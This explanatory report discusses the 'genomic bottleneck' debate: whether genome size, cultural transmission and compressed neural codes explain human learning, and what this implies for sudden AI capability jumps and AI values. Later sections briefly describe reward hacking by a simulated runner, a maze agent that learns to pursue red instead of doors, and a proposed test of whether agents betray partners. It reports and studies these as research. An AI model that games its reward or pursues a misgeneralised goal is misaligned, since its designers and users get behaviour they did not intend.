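A child learning English takes in nearly 2,000 bits a day, by the estimate described earlier, while selection may add only a few bits to the genome in a generation. Yet that child's own children will know no English at birth. Ngo calls the cause the "genomic bottleneck", which suggests that the genome lacks room for what parents know. If so, a network with more storage would avoid the problem. But the cause may instead be that brains have no way to write what they learn into genes, in which case the relevant question about AI is what one model can pass to the next.

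### Is the genome short of space?

The AI researcher John Wentworth objected to Ngo's claim soon after the debate with Yudkowsky appeared online. He argued that most of the genome is junk, so space can't be scarce. If animals would benefit from passing on more information, selection would have put the spare DNA to use long ago. Even if 63 megabytes of the human genome are functional, nearly 690 megabytes are left over.

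Wentworth added a second argument, which he described as a quick sketch. A genome or network with more adjustable parts than it needs can solve a problem in many ways, and some solutions depend on fewer parts than others. Suppose a network has ten weights with ten possible values each. If a solution depends on only four weights, the other six can take any value, so a million settings implement it. If it depends on seven, only a thousand do. A search by small changes is therefore more likely to find the solution that depends on fewer weights. If Wentworth is right, selection and gradient descent both tend to compress information, even when space isn't limited.

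A commenter replied that keeping junk DNA takes almost no resources, but useful DNA needs maintenance. Mutations in junk do no harm, while a mutation in a useful gene may ruin it, and selection then has to remove the damaged copies. The existence of junk therefore shows that copying DNA takes few resources, but not that a genome could easily hold more knowledge.

Geneticists use the term "mutation load" for the fitness a population loses to harmful mutations. Suppose each child has U new harmful mutations on average, and each one lowers fitness by a fixed proportion. In a large population, average fitness then settles at e^(−U) times what it would be without mutation. To keep its numbers steady, a species needs this many young per pair, even if nothing else kills any of them:

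2 × e^U

A couple would need 5.4 young if U is 1, and 40 if U is 3. Human children have roughly 70 new mutations each. If all of them were harmful, a couple would need about 5 × 10³⁰ children, which is one reason biologists think most human DNA has no function. If 8.2 per cent of the genome is functional, about six of the 70 mutations fall in functional DNA, and many of those do no damage. Sexual reproduction also reduces the load from harmful mutations.

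A related limit, the error threshold, applies to the length of a message. Suppose a stretch of L bases is useful only if every base is right, and each base mutates with probability u per generation. A parent passes the stretch on intact with a probability of about e^(−uL). If the intact version multiplies the number of offspring by a, it can last only if

a × e^(−uL) > 1, or in other words L < ln(a) ÷ u

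In humans, the chance u that a given base mutates in one generation is about one in 80 million. A stretch of DNA that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring can therefore be at most about 800,000 bases long, which is 200 kilobytes of information.

Wentworth accepted that he had overlooked this mechanism but denied that it creates a bottleneck. He argued that mutation limits how much information each gene can hold, but not how many genes the genome can have. A gene of 1,000 bases has to raise the number of offspring by about one in 80,000 to make up for its own mutations, whether the genome has a hundred such genes or a hundred thousand, provided that they do mostly separate jobs.

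Another commenter thought that all the genes share the limited information that selection provides. If an average individual has n children and one survives to replace it, selection provides log₂(n) bits per generation to correct errors anywhere in the genome. Once mutations destroy more than that, the species loses some function elsewhere for each gene it adds.

Both can be right. Each added gene multiplies the number of young a pair needs by the same factor, only slightly above one, but with enough genes the total exceeds what a species that raises few young can produce. Hledík and colleagues showed that weak selection on many genes can achieve far more per death than the log₂(n) formula allows, so the exact limit is uncertain.

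Even so, the genome could probably maintain the information a baby would need to know English at birth, but selection would take too long to put it there. At two bits per base, the 12.5 million bits of a native speaker's English would fit into 6.25 million bases. Even if a single mutation ruined all of this DNA, the formula above implies that it could last if it gave its carriers about 8 per cent more offspring. Being able to talk from birth might well give them that advantage. But at 600 bits per generation, selection would need about 21,000 generations, or more than 400,000 years, to write the language into the genome, and English is roughly 1,500 years old.

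### Four possible causes

Ngo replied to the commenters that they were all describing real but different things. He listed four possible reasons why genomes contain so few skills and so little knowledge:

- **It is hard to get information in.** Nothing transfers what a parent's brain has learned into the parent's genes.
- **It is hard to get information out.** Genes affect a child's brain only through the way it grows.
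- **Large genomes are costly.**
- **The information would be of little use.**

Ngo used "genomic bottleneck" to mean the first three combined, though he thought Wentworth was probably right that cost was not the main one. He said his claim would be false if genomes hold little knowledge mainly because more knowledge would not help, but he considered that unlikely.

Fawns can walk shortly after birth. Walking requires a brain to time the contractions of many muscles and correct for a stumble, so genes can evidently build complicated skills into a brain. This counts against a commenter's suggestion that a genome can install "be more interested in people" but nothing as specific as how to add numbers. Ngo, who brought up fawns himself, conceded that human babies may be unable to walk because walking at birth would do them little good (their parents carry them). But he pointed out that deer had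 a very long time to evolve the skill, and he was more interested in rapid changes.

Other innate behaviours are harder to interpret. Captive beavers chew wood even when they have nothing to build, so their genes may specify a liking for chewing and leave dam building partly to experience. One commenter attributed some bees' cleaning behaviour, which protects them from a disease, to a single gene. Even if he is right, that gene need not contain the instructions for cleaning, because one gene can switch on a behaviour that depends on thousands of other genes. Similarly, one bit can determine which language a bilingual model answers in.

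Making flint tools would be harder for genes to hardwire than walking. Deer have had four legs and the same gravity for millions of years, but the best way to strike a flint depends on the stone, the hammer and the tool someone wants. Another commenter asked whether a few mutations could hardwire a toolmaker's movements. He doubted it, and thought selection had favoured general learning because genes couldn't keep up with changes in how a species lives.

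Selection can only store information that stays true for longer than selection takes to store it. In the wolf example at the start of this report, the gene version for longer legs took almost fifty generations to rise in frequency from 10 to 90 per cent, even though it gave an unusually large advantage. Fifty human generations last about a thousand years. How to balance on two legs stays the same for that long, but the location of this year's berries doesn't. Selection's slowness is enough to explain why each generation has to learn such short-lived facts afresh, however large the genome.

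### How learning can guide selection

What animals learn can indirectly affect their species' genes. In the 1890s, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others suggested that if learning a skill helps an animal survive, selection will favour animals that need to learn less of it. Over many generations, part of the skill may become innate, although no animal genetically passes on what it learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

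Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a 1987 simulation. Each of their 1,000 organisms had a brain with 20 switches, and the brain was useful only if all 20 were in the right position. One gene controlled each switch. It could fix the switch in the right position, fix it in the wrong one, or leave it for the organism to set. At the start, about a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half left the switch open. During its life, an organism made up to 1,000 attempts, each time setting its open switches at random, and stopped if it found the right combination. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

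1 + 19 × (attempts left over) ÷ 1,000

Without learning, this problem is almost hopeless. The switches have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A thousand organisms with fixed brains could test at most a thousand of them per generation, and an organism with 19 correct switches would be no fitter than one with none. Even if an organism had the correct combination, mating would mix its genes with another's, so its offspring would probably lose the combination.

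With learning, any organism without a wrong gene had some chance of success. About three of the first thousand organisms had no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ is 0.3 per cent). Those with fewer open switches tended to succeed sooner and left more offspring. Within a few dozen generations, the wrong genes had almost disappeared and the right ones had become common.

Many switches stayed open, however, because an organism with few open switches learns their settings so quickly that knowing them at birth hardly helps. By the formula above, going from ten open switches to nine raises the average score by 48 per cent, from 7.9 to 11.7, while going from two to one raises it by only 0.2 per cent.

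This result gives more weight to a possibility that Ngo considered unlikely, that genes lack part of what parents know because their children can learn it with little effort. But Hinton and Nowlan's organisms faced the same problem in every generation. If the right combination had changed every few generations, the genes fixed for the old one would have become a handicap.

### Culture as a second channel

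Culture lets knowledge pass from brain to brain without going through genes. Turchin, who teaches a course on cultural evolution, says the theorists Richerson and Boyd define culture broadly as socially transmitted information. Suppose a toolmaker spends ten years finding out which stones flake well. If she works alone, the knowledge dies with her. An apprentice who watches her can learn it in one year and spend the other nine finding out something new.

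Culture can also change which genes selection favours. The biologists Russell Bonduriansky and Troy Day describe the best-studied case in the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis interview *Extended Heredity*. Where people kept cows and drank raw milk, adults who could digest milk got more nourishment from it, so mutations that keep the milk-digesting enzyme active throughout life spread. Bonduriansky and Day think culture and genes have influenced each other in this way only in humans and perhaps a few other species.

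Pope estimated how much faster culture is than selection. He assumed that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years = about 1.26 billion updates

Selection makes one update in that time. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, the equivalent of 126,000 updates still reaches the next generation. Pope concluded that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

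This calculation treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative. Pope thought this favoured selection, because brains probably learn more from each update. The fraction of 1 in 10,000 is also an assumption. Counting bits gives a rough check. Landauer put an adult's memory at about a billion bits, and one ten-thousandth of that is 100,000 bits. If selection adds one bit per generation, culture is 100,000 times as fast, in agreement with Pope. If selection adds 600 bits, culture is about 170 times as fast. The size of culture's advantage is therefore very uncertain, but either figure would let culture overtake genes within a short part of human history.

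### Why Pope expects no such jump in AI

People who expect a "sharp left turn", the sudden leap in AI abilities that Soares predicts, often cite human history. Natural selection improved our ancestors slowly for millions of years, and then their descendants built cities and rockets in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes this jump to people becoming able to pass on a useful share of what they learned. Before that, the brains of each generation went through billions of steps of learning, and the results were lost at death, so the smooth improvement of brains mattered little. Afterward, progress ran at the speed of learning instead of the speed of selection. On this account, the jump happened because humans got around a flaw peculiar to evolution, not because intelligence in general tends to leap forward.

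AI developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the weights. To lose as much learning as humans do each generation, they would have to train millions of small models from scratch, delete each one, and keep only a slight adjustment to the design. Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes predicting some of the model's abilities from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that tuning GPT-4's design took as much computation in total as the final training run.

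He also cites research on training with two nested loops, the arrangement closest to evolution's. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

Pope therefore thinks AI has no untapped reserve comparable to the one that culture released. He also says that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the speed of AI progress. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars when that company's cars explode. He does think AI could advance very fast if AIs do AI research or produce better training data for themselves. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did, and thinks researchers could study both in advance on existing systems.

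### Did passing on more knowledge cause the human jump?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit called Pope's history something between "speculative" and "wrong" in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Many animals pass on information outside their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their young through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one. Kulveit argued that such neurons should let monkeys copy a great deal from their parents. If any animal could make enormous gains by passing on more, it is odd that monkeys never got them.

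Kulveit suggested instead that cultural evolution made additional learning worth having. Once people passed each idea on to more than one other person on average, ideas could spread and change as genes do, but much faster. This second evolutionary process then led to the use of fire, language and trade. He also warned against inferring what started cultural evolution from what humans are like today, because people have lived with culture for about ten thousand generations and selection has adapted them to it. Similarly, Chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but their ancestors didn't become dogs because they were unusually docile wolves.

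Pope answered that the animal channels are already full. A young monkey gets a head start from its mother, but it is no larger than the one she had, so nothing accumulates. The amount passed on kept growing only in humans. Pope said he had never tried to explain why this happened to humans. He thinks a large reserve of wasted learning may be necessary but not sufficient for a sudden rise, and that AI lacks this reserve. Kulveit replied that Pope's claim was becoming more general, which made it easier to defend but less informative about AI. He considered language a better way of using existing channels, like a modem that sends far more data over an old telephone line.

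A small calculation shows how both could be partly right. Suppose each generation makes 100 discoveries and passes on a share r of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge then levels off at

100 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 50 per cent, the stock stops growing at 200 discoveries, as in Pope's full channel. If r is 90 per cent, it stops at 1,000, and if r is 99 per cent, at 10,000. Raising r from 90 to 99 per cent improves copying by only a tenth but makes the final stock ten times as large. A new way of communicating could therefore have had an effect far out of proportion to the extra information it carried, as Kulveit suspected. At 99 per cent, the stock takes about 300 generations, or 6,000 years, to come within 5 per cent of its limit.

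The archaeological record doesn't settle the matter. One of Kulveit's commenters claimed that Neanderthal stone tools didn't advance at all in about 500,000 years, whereas human technology has advanced faster and faster. That overstates the contrast, since Neanderthals adopted new ways of working stone and made glue from birch bark. Another commenter pointed out that early *Homo sapiens* made no impressive leap either. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming, independently in several places, only about 12,000 years ago. He suspected that selection had reorganised the brain in the meantime, which would leave few traces in bones. Slow accumulation of culture would also produce such a delay.

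### Does a known cause make the human case irrelevant?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supposed for the sake of argument that Pope had the history right, but objected to what Pope inferred from it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argued that we would have to give up almost all historical comparisons if we ignored every precedent whose cause we understand and can't find in exactly the same form in AI. He thought even the example with the clowns would be some evidence, because if the company with the best-selling cars had been using landmines as hubcaps, people would have reason to trust other large companies less.

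Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's two routes to rapid progress closely resemble culture. An AI that helps develop its successor is like a person who works out how to educate others, and an AI that writes training data is like a parent who prepares lessons for a child. He saw no reason why AI would need a billion-to-one imbalance for the resemblance to matter.

He proposed imagining a past in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people deliberately tried to maximise their genetic fitness throughout. Anyone who knew of such a history would surely worry less about AI, so our actual history must be some reason to worry more.

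Pope answered in terms of probabilities. Call the hypothesis that intelligence tends to leap forward in any system G. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis by this ratio:

(chance of the evidence if G is true) ÷ (chance of the evidence if G is false)

In Soares's argument, a human leap is almost certain if G is true and almost impossible if G is false, so the leap is strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain in either case, because culture was bound to preserve so much learning that had been lost with each generation. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the leap doesn't change the odds of G. He considers Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, so the fact that it didn't happen isn't evidence either way.

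The answer depends on how sure we are about culture. If the human leap had an even chance without G and was certain with it, the likelihood ratio is 2, and someone who gave G a probability of 50 per cent should raise it to 67 per cent. Kulveit's doubts matter most here. If nobody knows why culture took off in humans and not in other apes, it is hard to claim that the leap was bound to happen. Human history would then be modest evidence of a general tendency, much weaker than Soares needs but stronger than Pope allows.

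Pope also objected that Mowshowitz had treated Pope's conditions as applying to any dangerous leap, when he had meant them only for a leap with the same cause as the human one. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how likely leaps with other causes are.

### What one AI model passes to the next

Engineers can copy a model's weights without losing anything, so in the calculation above r could be 100 per cent. They still train many new models from scratch. Pope argues that reusing old weights would change little, because each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 per cent as much as the newest (one tenth, plus one hundredth, and so on). Reusing all that computation would be a small gain compared with what humans gained from culture.

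Models can also learn from other models through distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. Suppose a text continues with "tea", but "coffee" would have been almost as likely. A model trained only on the text gets just "tea", while one trained on a teacher model's full list of probabilities also learns that "coffee" was nearly as good and "gravel" was not. Pope describes culture as a kind of distillation, since each generation gives the next better material to learn from than raw experience. Replying to a comment on the importance of language, Kulveit said that developers usually transfer a model's implicit knowledge by having it write a huge number of examples in ordinary language for another model to learn from. He could imagine a format better suited to networks, and said that switching to one might produce a jump like the one he thinks language produced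 in humans.

A model can also help to train a better version of itself if there is a way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set of maths problems on any one attempt. If it makes 20 independent attempts at each problem, it will solve about 88 per cent of them at least once. A program checks the answers, developers train the next model on the correct ones, and the cycle starts again from a higher success rate. In his answer to Mowshowitz, Pope said this process can produce very large improvements in chess, where the rules always determine who won, and in mathematical proofs. In most fields the checker's scores eventually stop matching real quality. No program can reliably determine which of two scientific theories is better, so new scientific knowledge still depends on experiments.

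Byrnes made a similar point in *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025). He thought that for open-ended progress, a system must generate ideas, select the good ones and accumulate them, as scientists do when they drop refuted claims from the next textbook. He judged that no publicly available model in January 2025 could do all three to any significant degree. Training on checked answers combines all three in a limited way, but the accumulation happens in training runs that developers organise, and only for tasks with a reliable checker.

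Outside training, AI still resembles animals before culture, as Pope describes them. In 2023, Kulveit proposed a test that involves explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether it can still use the explanation. A person would remember it, but a model with fixed weights can't use it unless someone supplies it again. A widely used model may hold millions of conversations a day and lose what it learned in nearly all of them. Pope's claim that AI has no large reserve of wasted learning doesn't cover this loss, because it is about the computing power spent on training. How much useful learning is lost this way depends on how much of what models work out in conversations is both correct and new, and much of it is probably neither.

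AI systems now also write research code, so they influence the program that sets up their successors. By contrast, Pope notes that evolution changed the human brain's design very little while culture was taking off, and that people have so far been unable to redesign it themselves. In the calculation about discoveries, AI-written code raises the number each generation makes, while better copying raises the share that generation keeps.

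How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent of all the work instantly, including choosing experiments and interpreting them, research goes ten times as fast. For research to go 100,000 times as fast, everything else, including waiting for experiments to run, would have to take no more than 1/100,000 of the original time. This supports Pope's view that AI research will not repeat the jump he attributes to culture. But Mowshowitz expects many copies of an AI researcher to work in parallel at machine speed, and even a tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into one.

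## What changes when a learner must be built from a short code?

To study the effect of a short code, researchers can build one neural network from such a code, train another directly, and compare the two. The equivalent experiment in humans is impossible, because it would require rerunning evolution with a larger genome to see whether people turned out less adaptable or less kind.

### Zador's argument for wiring rules

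The term "genomic bottleneck" comes from neuroscience. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders can hunt from the start, which leaves little time for trial and error. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and a pup raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

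A species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth would lose fewer young and breed sooner than one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest, if both end up equally capable. But facts such as where fruit grows change too fast for genes to encode, so Zador expects animals to combine inborn skill with learning. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so they are born able to make maps and fill them in from experience.

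A mammal's genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode innate skills as rules for wiring the brain. Zador suggests that this restriction may make the rules better. His example is guessing the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and the line through these points leads to 10. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through the same four points and then go to any value, such as 42. Researchers call a restriction that discourages such needless flexibility a regulariser. A small genome might act as one by excluding wiring that suits only the exact circumstances of an animal's ancestors. Zador points out that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, as one would expect if selection had found a general design.

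He also mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Since the human genome could have been much larger, he thinks its limited size might be "a feature rather than a bug". This is weak evidence, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA may be junk, and the human genome may contain little useful information simply because selection adds information slowly.

### Why short codes favour repetition

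Suppose an animal's eye has 100 patches, and each patch needs an edge detector. A detector has nine connections, and one bit per connection determines whether it excites or inhibits. Specifying all 100 detectors separately takes 900 bits. Specifying one detector takes nine bits, and an instruction to repeat it in every patch might take another 20, for a total of 29.

If the genome has only 100 bits for the eye, specifying a separate detector for each patch would cover 11 patches and leave the rest blind. The repeated detector covers the whole eye. It also works in the top left corner even if no ancestor ever had to notice an edge there, in which case selection could not have improved a separate detector for that corner.

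The remaining 71 bits can encode exceptions. Each exception needs 16 bits, seven to pick out one of the 100 patches and nine to specify a different detector for it, so the code has room for four. Selection would tend to keep the four most useful ones. A code of this length therefore produces a general rule with a few exceptions, while a code of 900 bits could give every patch its own detector.

A short code can still produce a complicated brain. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction fits in a sentence, but carrying it out takes a lot of computation and produces a very complicated network. Similarly, a genome that specifies a good learning rule can lead to an adult brain full of exceptions, all acquired after birth.

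### Networks that generate other networks

Researchers had been building networks from compact codes, an approach called indirect encoding, for years before Zador's essay. In HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues published in 2009, an evolutionary algorithm designs a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying this small network to every pair of neurons sets the connections of a large one. Hypernetworks, which David Ha and colleagues introduced in 2016, also use one network to generate another's weights, but they are trained by gradient descent. In 2019, Adam Gaier and Ha found networks that could perform simple tasks even when all their connections had the same strength, which showed that the pattern of connections alone can enable a network to perform a task.

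A compact code can also specify how a network learns. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) lists both kinds of work as versions of the genomic bottleneck, and its examples include a method that merges the learning rules of similar connections. But according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, attempts to evolve networks had not yet reproduced nature's inventiveness well enough to discover powerful architectures systematically.

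Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much of a trained network's skill survives compression. They used a small "genome network" to generate the weights of a larger "task network". Each neuron in the task network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks:

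1. The task network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
2. The genome network trains to predict the task network's weights from the labels.
3. The genome network's predictions become the task network's new starting weights.
4. The cycle repeats, 500 times in the image experiments.

The first step represents an animal's lifetime of learning, and the whole cycle represents evolution. In the early rounds of the harder image task, the researchers kept most of the trained weights and only gradually replaced them with generated ones, because a deep network can't learn at all when its weights come from an untrained genome network.

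In principle, the researchers wanted a genome network G that minimises

(task network's error before learning) + λ × (information in G)

where λ sets how much a longer code counts against it. In practice, they fixed the size of the genome network and minimised the error. They measured compression by dividing the number of parameters in the task network by the number in the genome network.

One task was to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and a harder one was to sort colour photographs into ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes (CIFAR-10). Guessing is correct 10 per cent of the time in both. The last column gives the score of an ordinary network after full training.

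| Task | Parameters in task network | Compression | Correct before learning | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 470 times | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 146 times | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

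At the greatest compression in the digit task, 613 numbers generated more than 600,000 weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled these weights, the score fell to 10 per cent, so the skill depended on where each weight went. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so some of the benefit to later learning came just from having weights of suitable sizes.

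The method also worked for two video games. In BeamRider, the task network had 3.3 million parameters, and a genome network about a five-hundredth of that size gave almost the full score before any learning. Scores stayed high at compressions of up to about 3,500-fold.

These experiments show that short codes for useful skills exist, but not that natural selection could find them. In the experiment, what the task network learns passes directly into the genome network, so learned changes are inherited. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, though they consider the overall effect similar to Darwinian evolution. A human cortex would also need much greater compression than the experiments achieved. Labels of 34 binary digits are enough to identify each of 10 billion neurons, but it remains unknown whether a tiny genome network could still generate useful wiring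 for so many.

### Does compression help with new tasks?

Ngo thought the bottleneck made humans better at new tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues first tested a similar idea by starting a network with the compressed digit weights and training it to recognise clothing. It learned slightly more slowly than a network that started with random weights. They suspected that recognising digits is too simple to require general knowledge of images.

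The photographs gave better results. A network that started from compressed weights trained on photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training data, compared with about 20 from a random start. However, the uncompressed weights helped just as much, so compression had preserved the benefit in a code 92 times smaller but had not increased it.

Compression itself helped only when the researchers transferred just the early layers, which detect simple visual features. With the first layer compressed, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 without compression. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, because those layers had specialised in the original categories.

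One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward and loses some for using force. With ordinary training, the runner often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With weights generated by a genome network about a fifth the size of the task network, it moved in a conventional way from the first attempt. The researchers then increased gravity by 50 per cent. Both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed one improved within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed one learned much more slowly because it first had to unlearn its odd way of moving. The learning curves come from only four training runs, with a small network and mild compression.

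The results support a modest version of Ngo's idea: compression can preserve skills useful for related tasks and sometimes discard quirks that interfere with those tasks. They don't test his larger claim about general learning ability. The training procedure rewarded genome networks for skill before learning, and the networks for photographs started ahead of ordinary ones but then learned no faster. Testing Ngo's larger claim would require choosing codes by how well their networks perform after a lifetime of learning in surroundings that keep changing.

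*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) later examined the wiring more closely, using networks that receive a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, the network reports whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones. In the other, it reports whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier. The network starts with a single group of neurons, or module, and gains another each time n increases. Each new module copies the internal wiring of the first, but its connections from the previous module need new weights. The researchers either trained these weights directly or had a small network generate them.

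Both methods produced networks that could handle every n up to 40. The connections into different modules were almost uncorrelated with direct training (average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14) but very similar with the generator (0.67 to 0.90). The generator's number of trainable parameters stayed nearly constant as the network it produced grew, while direct training needed thousands more for each large module.

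Hamidi and colleagues also measured regularity within each set of connections. If 80 neurons each connect to 80 others, their connections form a table of 6,400 weights. If every sender and every receiver has one number, and each weight is the product of the two, 160 numbers determine the whole table. Adding several such tables together allows more complicated patterns. Seven or fewer such tables were enough to reproduce the generated weights to 90 per cent accuracy, while random weights would need about 40.

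The generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their weights, especially when modules were small. Training them was less predictable, since some generators took a long time to start improving. A small generator almost inevitably produces regular wiring, so the more informative finding is that regular wiring could do the tasks just as well.

### Does gradient descent prefer simplicity anyway?

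Gradient descent may also produce compact, regular solutions even when it has room for complicated ones. Wentworth argues that training tends to find solutions that depend on few weights, which is a reason to expect this. If so, a small genome would explain less of what is special about brains.

The toy network with two weights shows another way gradient descent can favour simplicity. Its training example has inputs 2 and 1 and the right answer 3, so any weights that satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 give no error. If both weights start at zero, every step moves w₁ twice as far as w₂, and training ends at w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.6. Of all the weights that give no error, these have the smallest sum of squares, even though the error formula doesn't penalise large weights.

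A code with room for only one number would have to use it for both weights, which gives w₁ = w₂ = 1. This network and the directly trained one are both simple, and both answer the training example correctly. But for inputs 1 and 2, the directly trained network outputs 2.4 and the one from the short code outputs 3. The solution gradient descent reaches also depends on its starting point. From the original weights of 0.5 and 1, it ends at 0.9 and 1.2. So even if both processes tend to produce simple solutions, those solutions may differ and behave differently in new situations.

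Evidence from larger networks partly supports Wentworth. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that engineers can often remove 90 per cent of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so most of those weights were not essential. In Hamidi and colleagues' odd-or-even task, the directly trained connections became more regular with longer training, but in the matching task they stayed less regular even after long training. Similar connections would have worked for every module, but direct training did not arrive at that solution in either task.

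A network with irregular weights may still have a simple solution, though. Training starts from random weights, and those that hardly affect the answer may keep much of their initial randomness. By Wentworth's reasoning, we should expect this, just as we expect mutations to accumulate in junk DNA. Measuring regularity in the weights can therefore make a directly trained network's method look more complicated than it is.

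Language models also face an explicit limit. When they run out of room to memorise text, they are pushed towards general patterns. Engineers also build in repetition. The network for photographs applies the same small detectors across the whole image, and a language model uses the same weights at every position in a text. Like the eye built from 100 bits, these systems don't need to learn the same thing separately for each location.

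The remaining difference is how many exceptions each learner can store. Llama 3.1 405B can store billions of special cases alongside its general rules. A human brain can also learn a great many, but only after birth. If the bottleneck affects how people think, the effect should be clearest in what a baby is born with.

### From abilities to motives

In the HalfCheetah experiment, compression changed how the runner moved, but every runner earned reward for the same thing. Shuvaev and colleagues describe the tumbling and gliding that compression removed as "reward hacking", meaning that the network earns reward in a way nobody intended. Ordinary running was apparently easier to encode, so the result does not show that short codes make AI systems do what their designers intended.

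A preference for short codes helps only to the extent that short solutions are the ones people want. In some cases, the unintended solution may be easier to encode. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door was red. Recognising red requires less information than recognising doors of every shape, so a short code might well favour an agent that heads for anything red.

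Yudkowsky suggests that empathy reuses older machinery. Hamidi and colleagues' generator did something like this when it used similar wiring in every module. But their networks only answered questions about ones and zeros, with no other agents to help or exploit. An animal that predicts a rival's pain with its own pain circuits could use the prediction to hurt the rival more effectively, so a further experiment would have to show that compression favours concern for others over better ways of harming them.

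The same gap affects Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of honesty. They think human genes had no room for a full guide to lying. In the eye example, the general rule left room for four exceptions. A genome might likewise encode either "be honest" or "take what you can", with a few exceptions. Selection would favour one rule or the other depending on how the animals live, and the number of exceptions depends on how much information each one takes. None of the compression experiments measured either of these factors.

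*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes a research programme but reports no results from it. AI agents would go through stages modelled on evolution, from moving around to hunting, cooperating and using tools, and a compressed genome would carry their skills from one generation to the next. The paper compares this to the domestication of dogs, which can get along with people partly because both are social mammals with similar brain circuits. It predicts that such agents would share some of our basic values, and suggests comparing how the agents and animals weigh rewards against risks.

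Even if these agents turned out to be cooperative, the cause might be the social stages of their training and not the short code. To separate the two, researchers would need to give the same games and rewards to networks grown from codes of different lengths and to networks trained directly by gradient descent. They could then give each agent a chance to gain by betraying a partner in a way that never came up in training. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the bottleneck, agents grown from shorter codes should stay loyal more often.

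## Which human values can the genome specify?

Adults care about many things that newborns have no concept of, such as death, money and marriage. A gene could make adults dread death only by affecting how the brain reacts to a concept learned after birth. This limits which values selection could have given us, whatever the size of the genome.

### The problem of finding a learned concept

Alex Turner described this difficulty in July 2022, starting from AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect training to give the network a concept of a tree, and they would like to connect that concept to its goals. But before training they can't tell which of the network's numbers will encode the concept, so they can't write code that reads it. Turner argued that genes face the same obstacle:

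1. People learn the concept of death during their lives.
2. The neurons that come to represent it have no location that the genome could predict.
3. A circuit that genes lay down in advance can connect only to predictable locations.
4. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and then produces fear.
5. The same applies to other learned concepts, such as power, family, social status and being scammed.
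6. What genes specify directly must therefore be fairly simple, and most values must arise from it through learning.

Turner made an exception for the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone, so genes could wire a crude detector for cute faces to them and connect the detector to reward.

One possible objection to the second step is that brains have similar layouts, so a circuit might be able to look for the concept of a person at a fixed distance from the visual areas. Turner replied that people blind from birth use much of their visual cortex for other things, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else, yet they care about people as much as anyone does. Byrnes added that even if the concept of death lay in the same cubic millimetre of everyone's brain, it would not involve the same neurons. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains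 tens of thousands of them.

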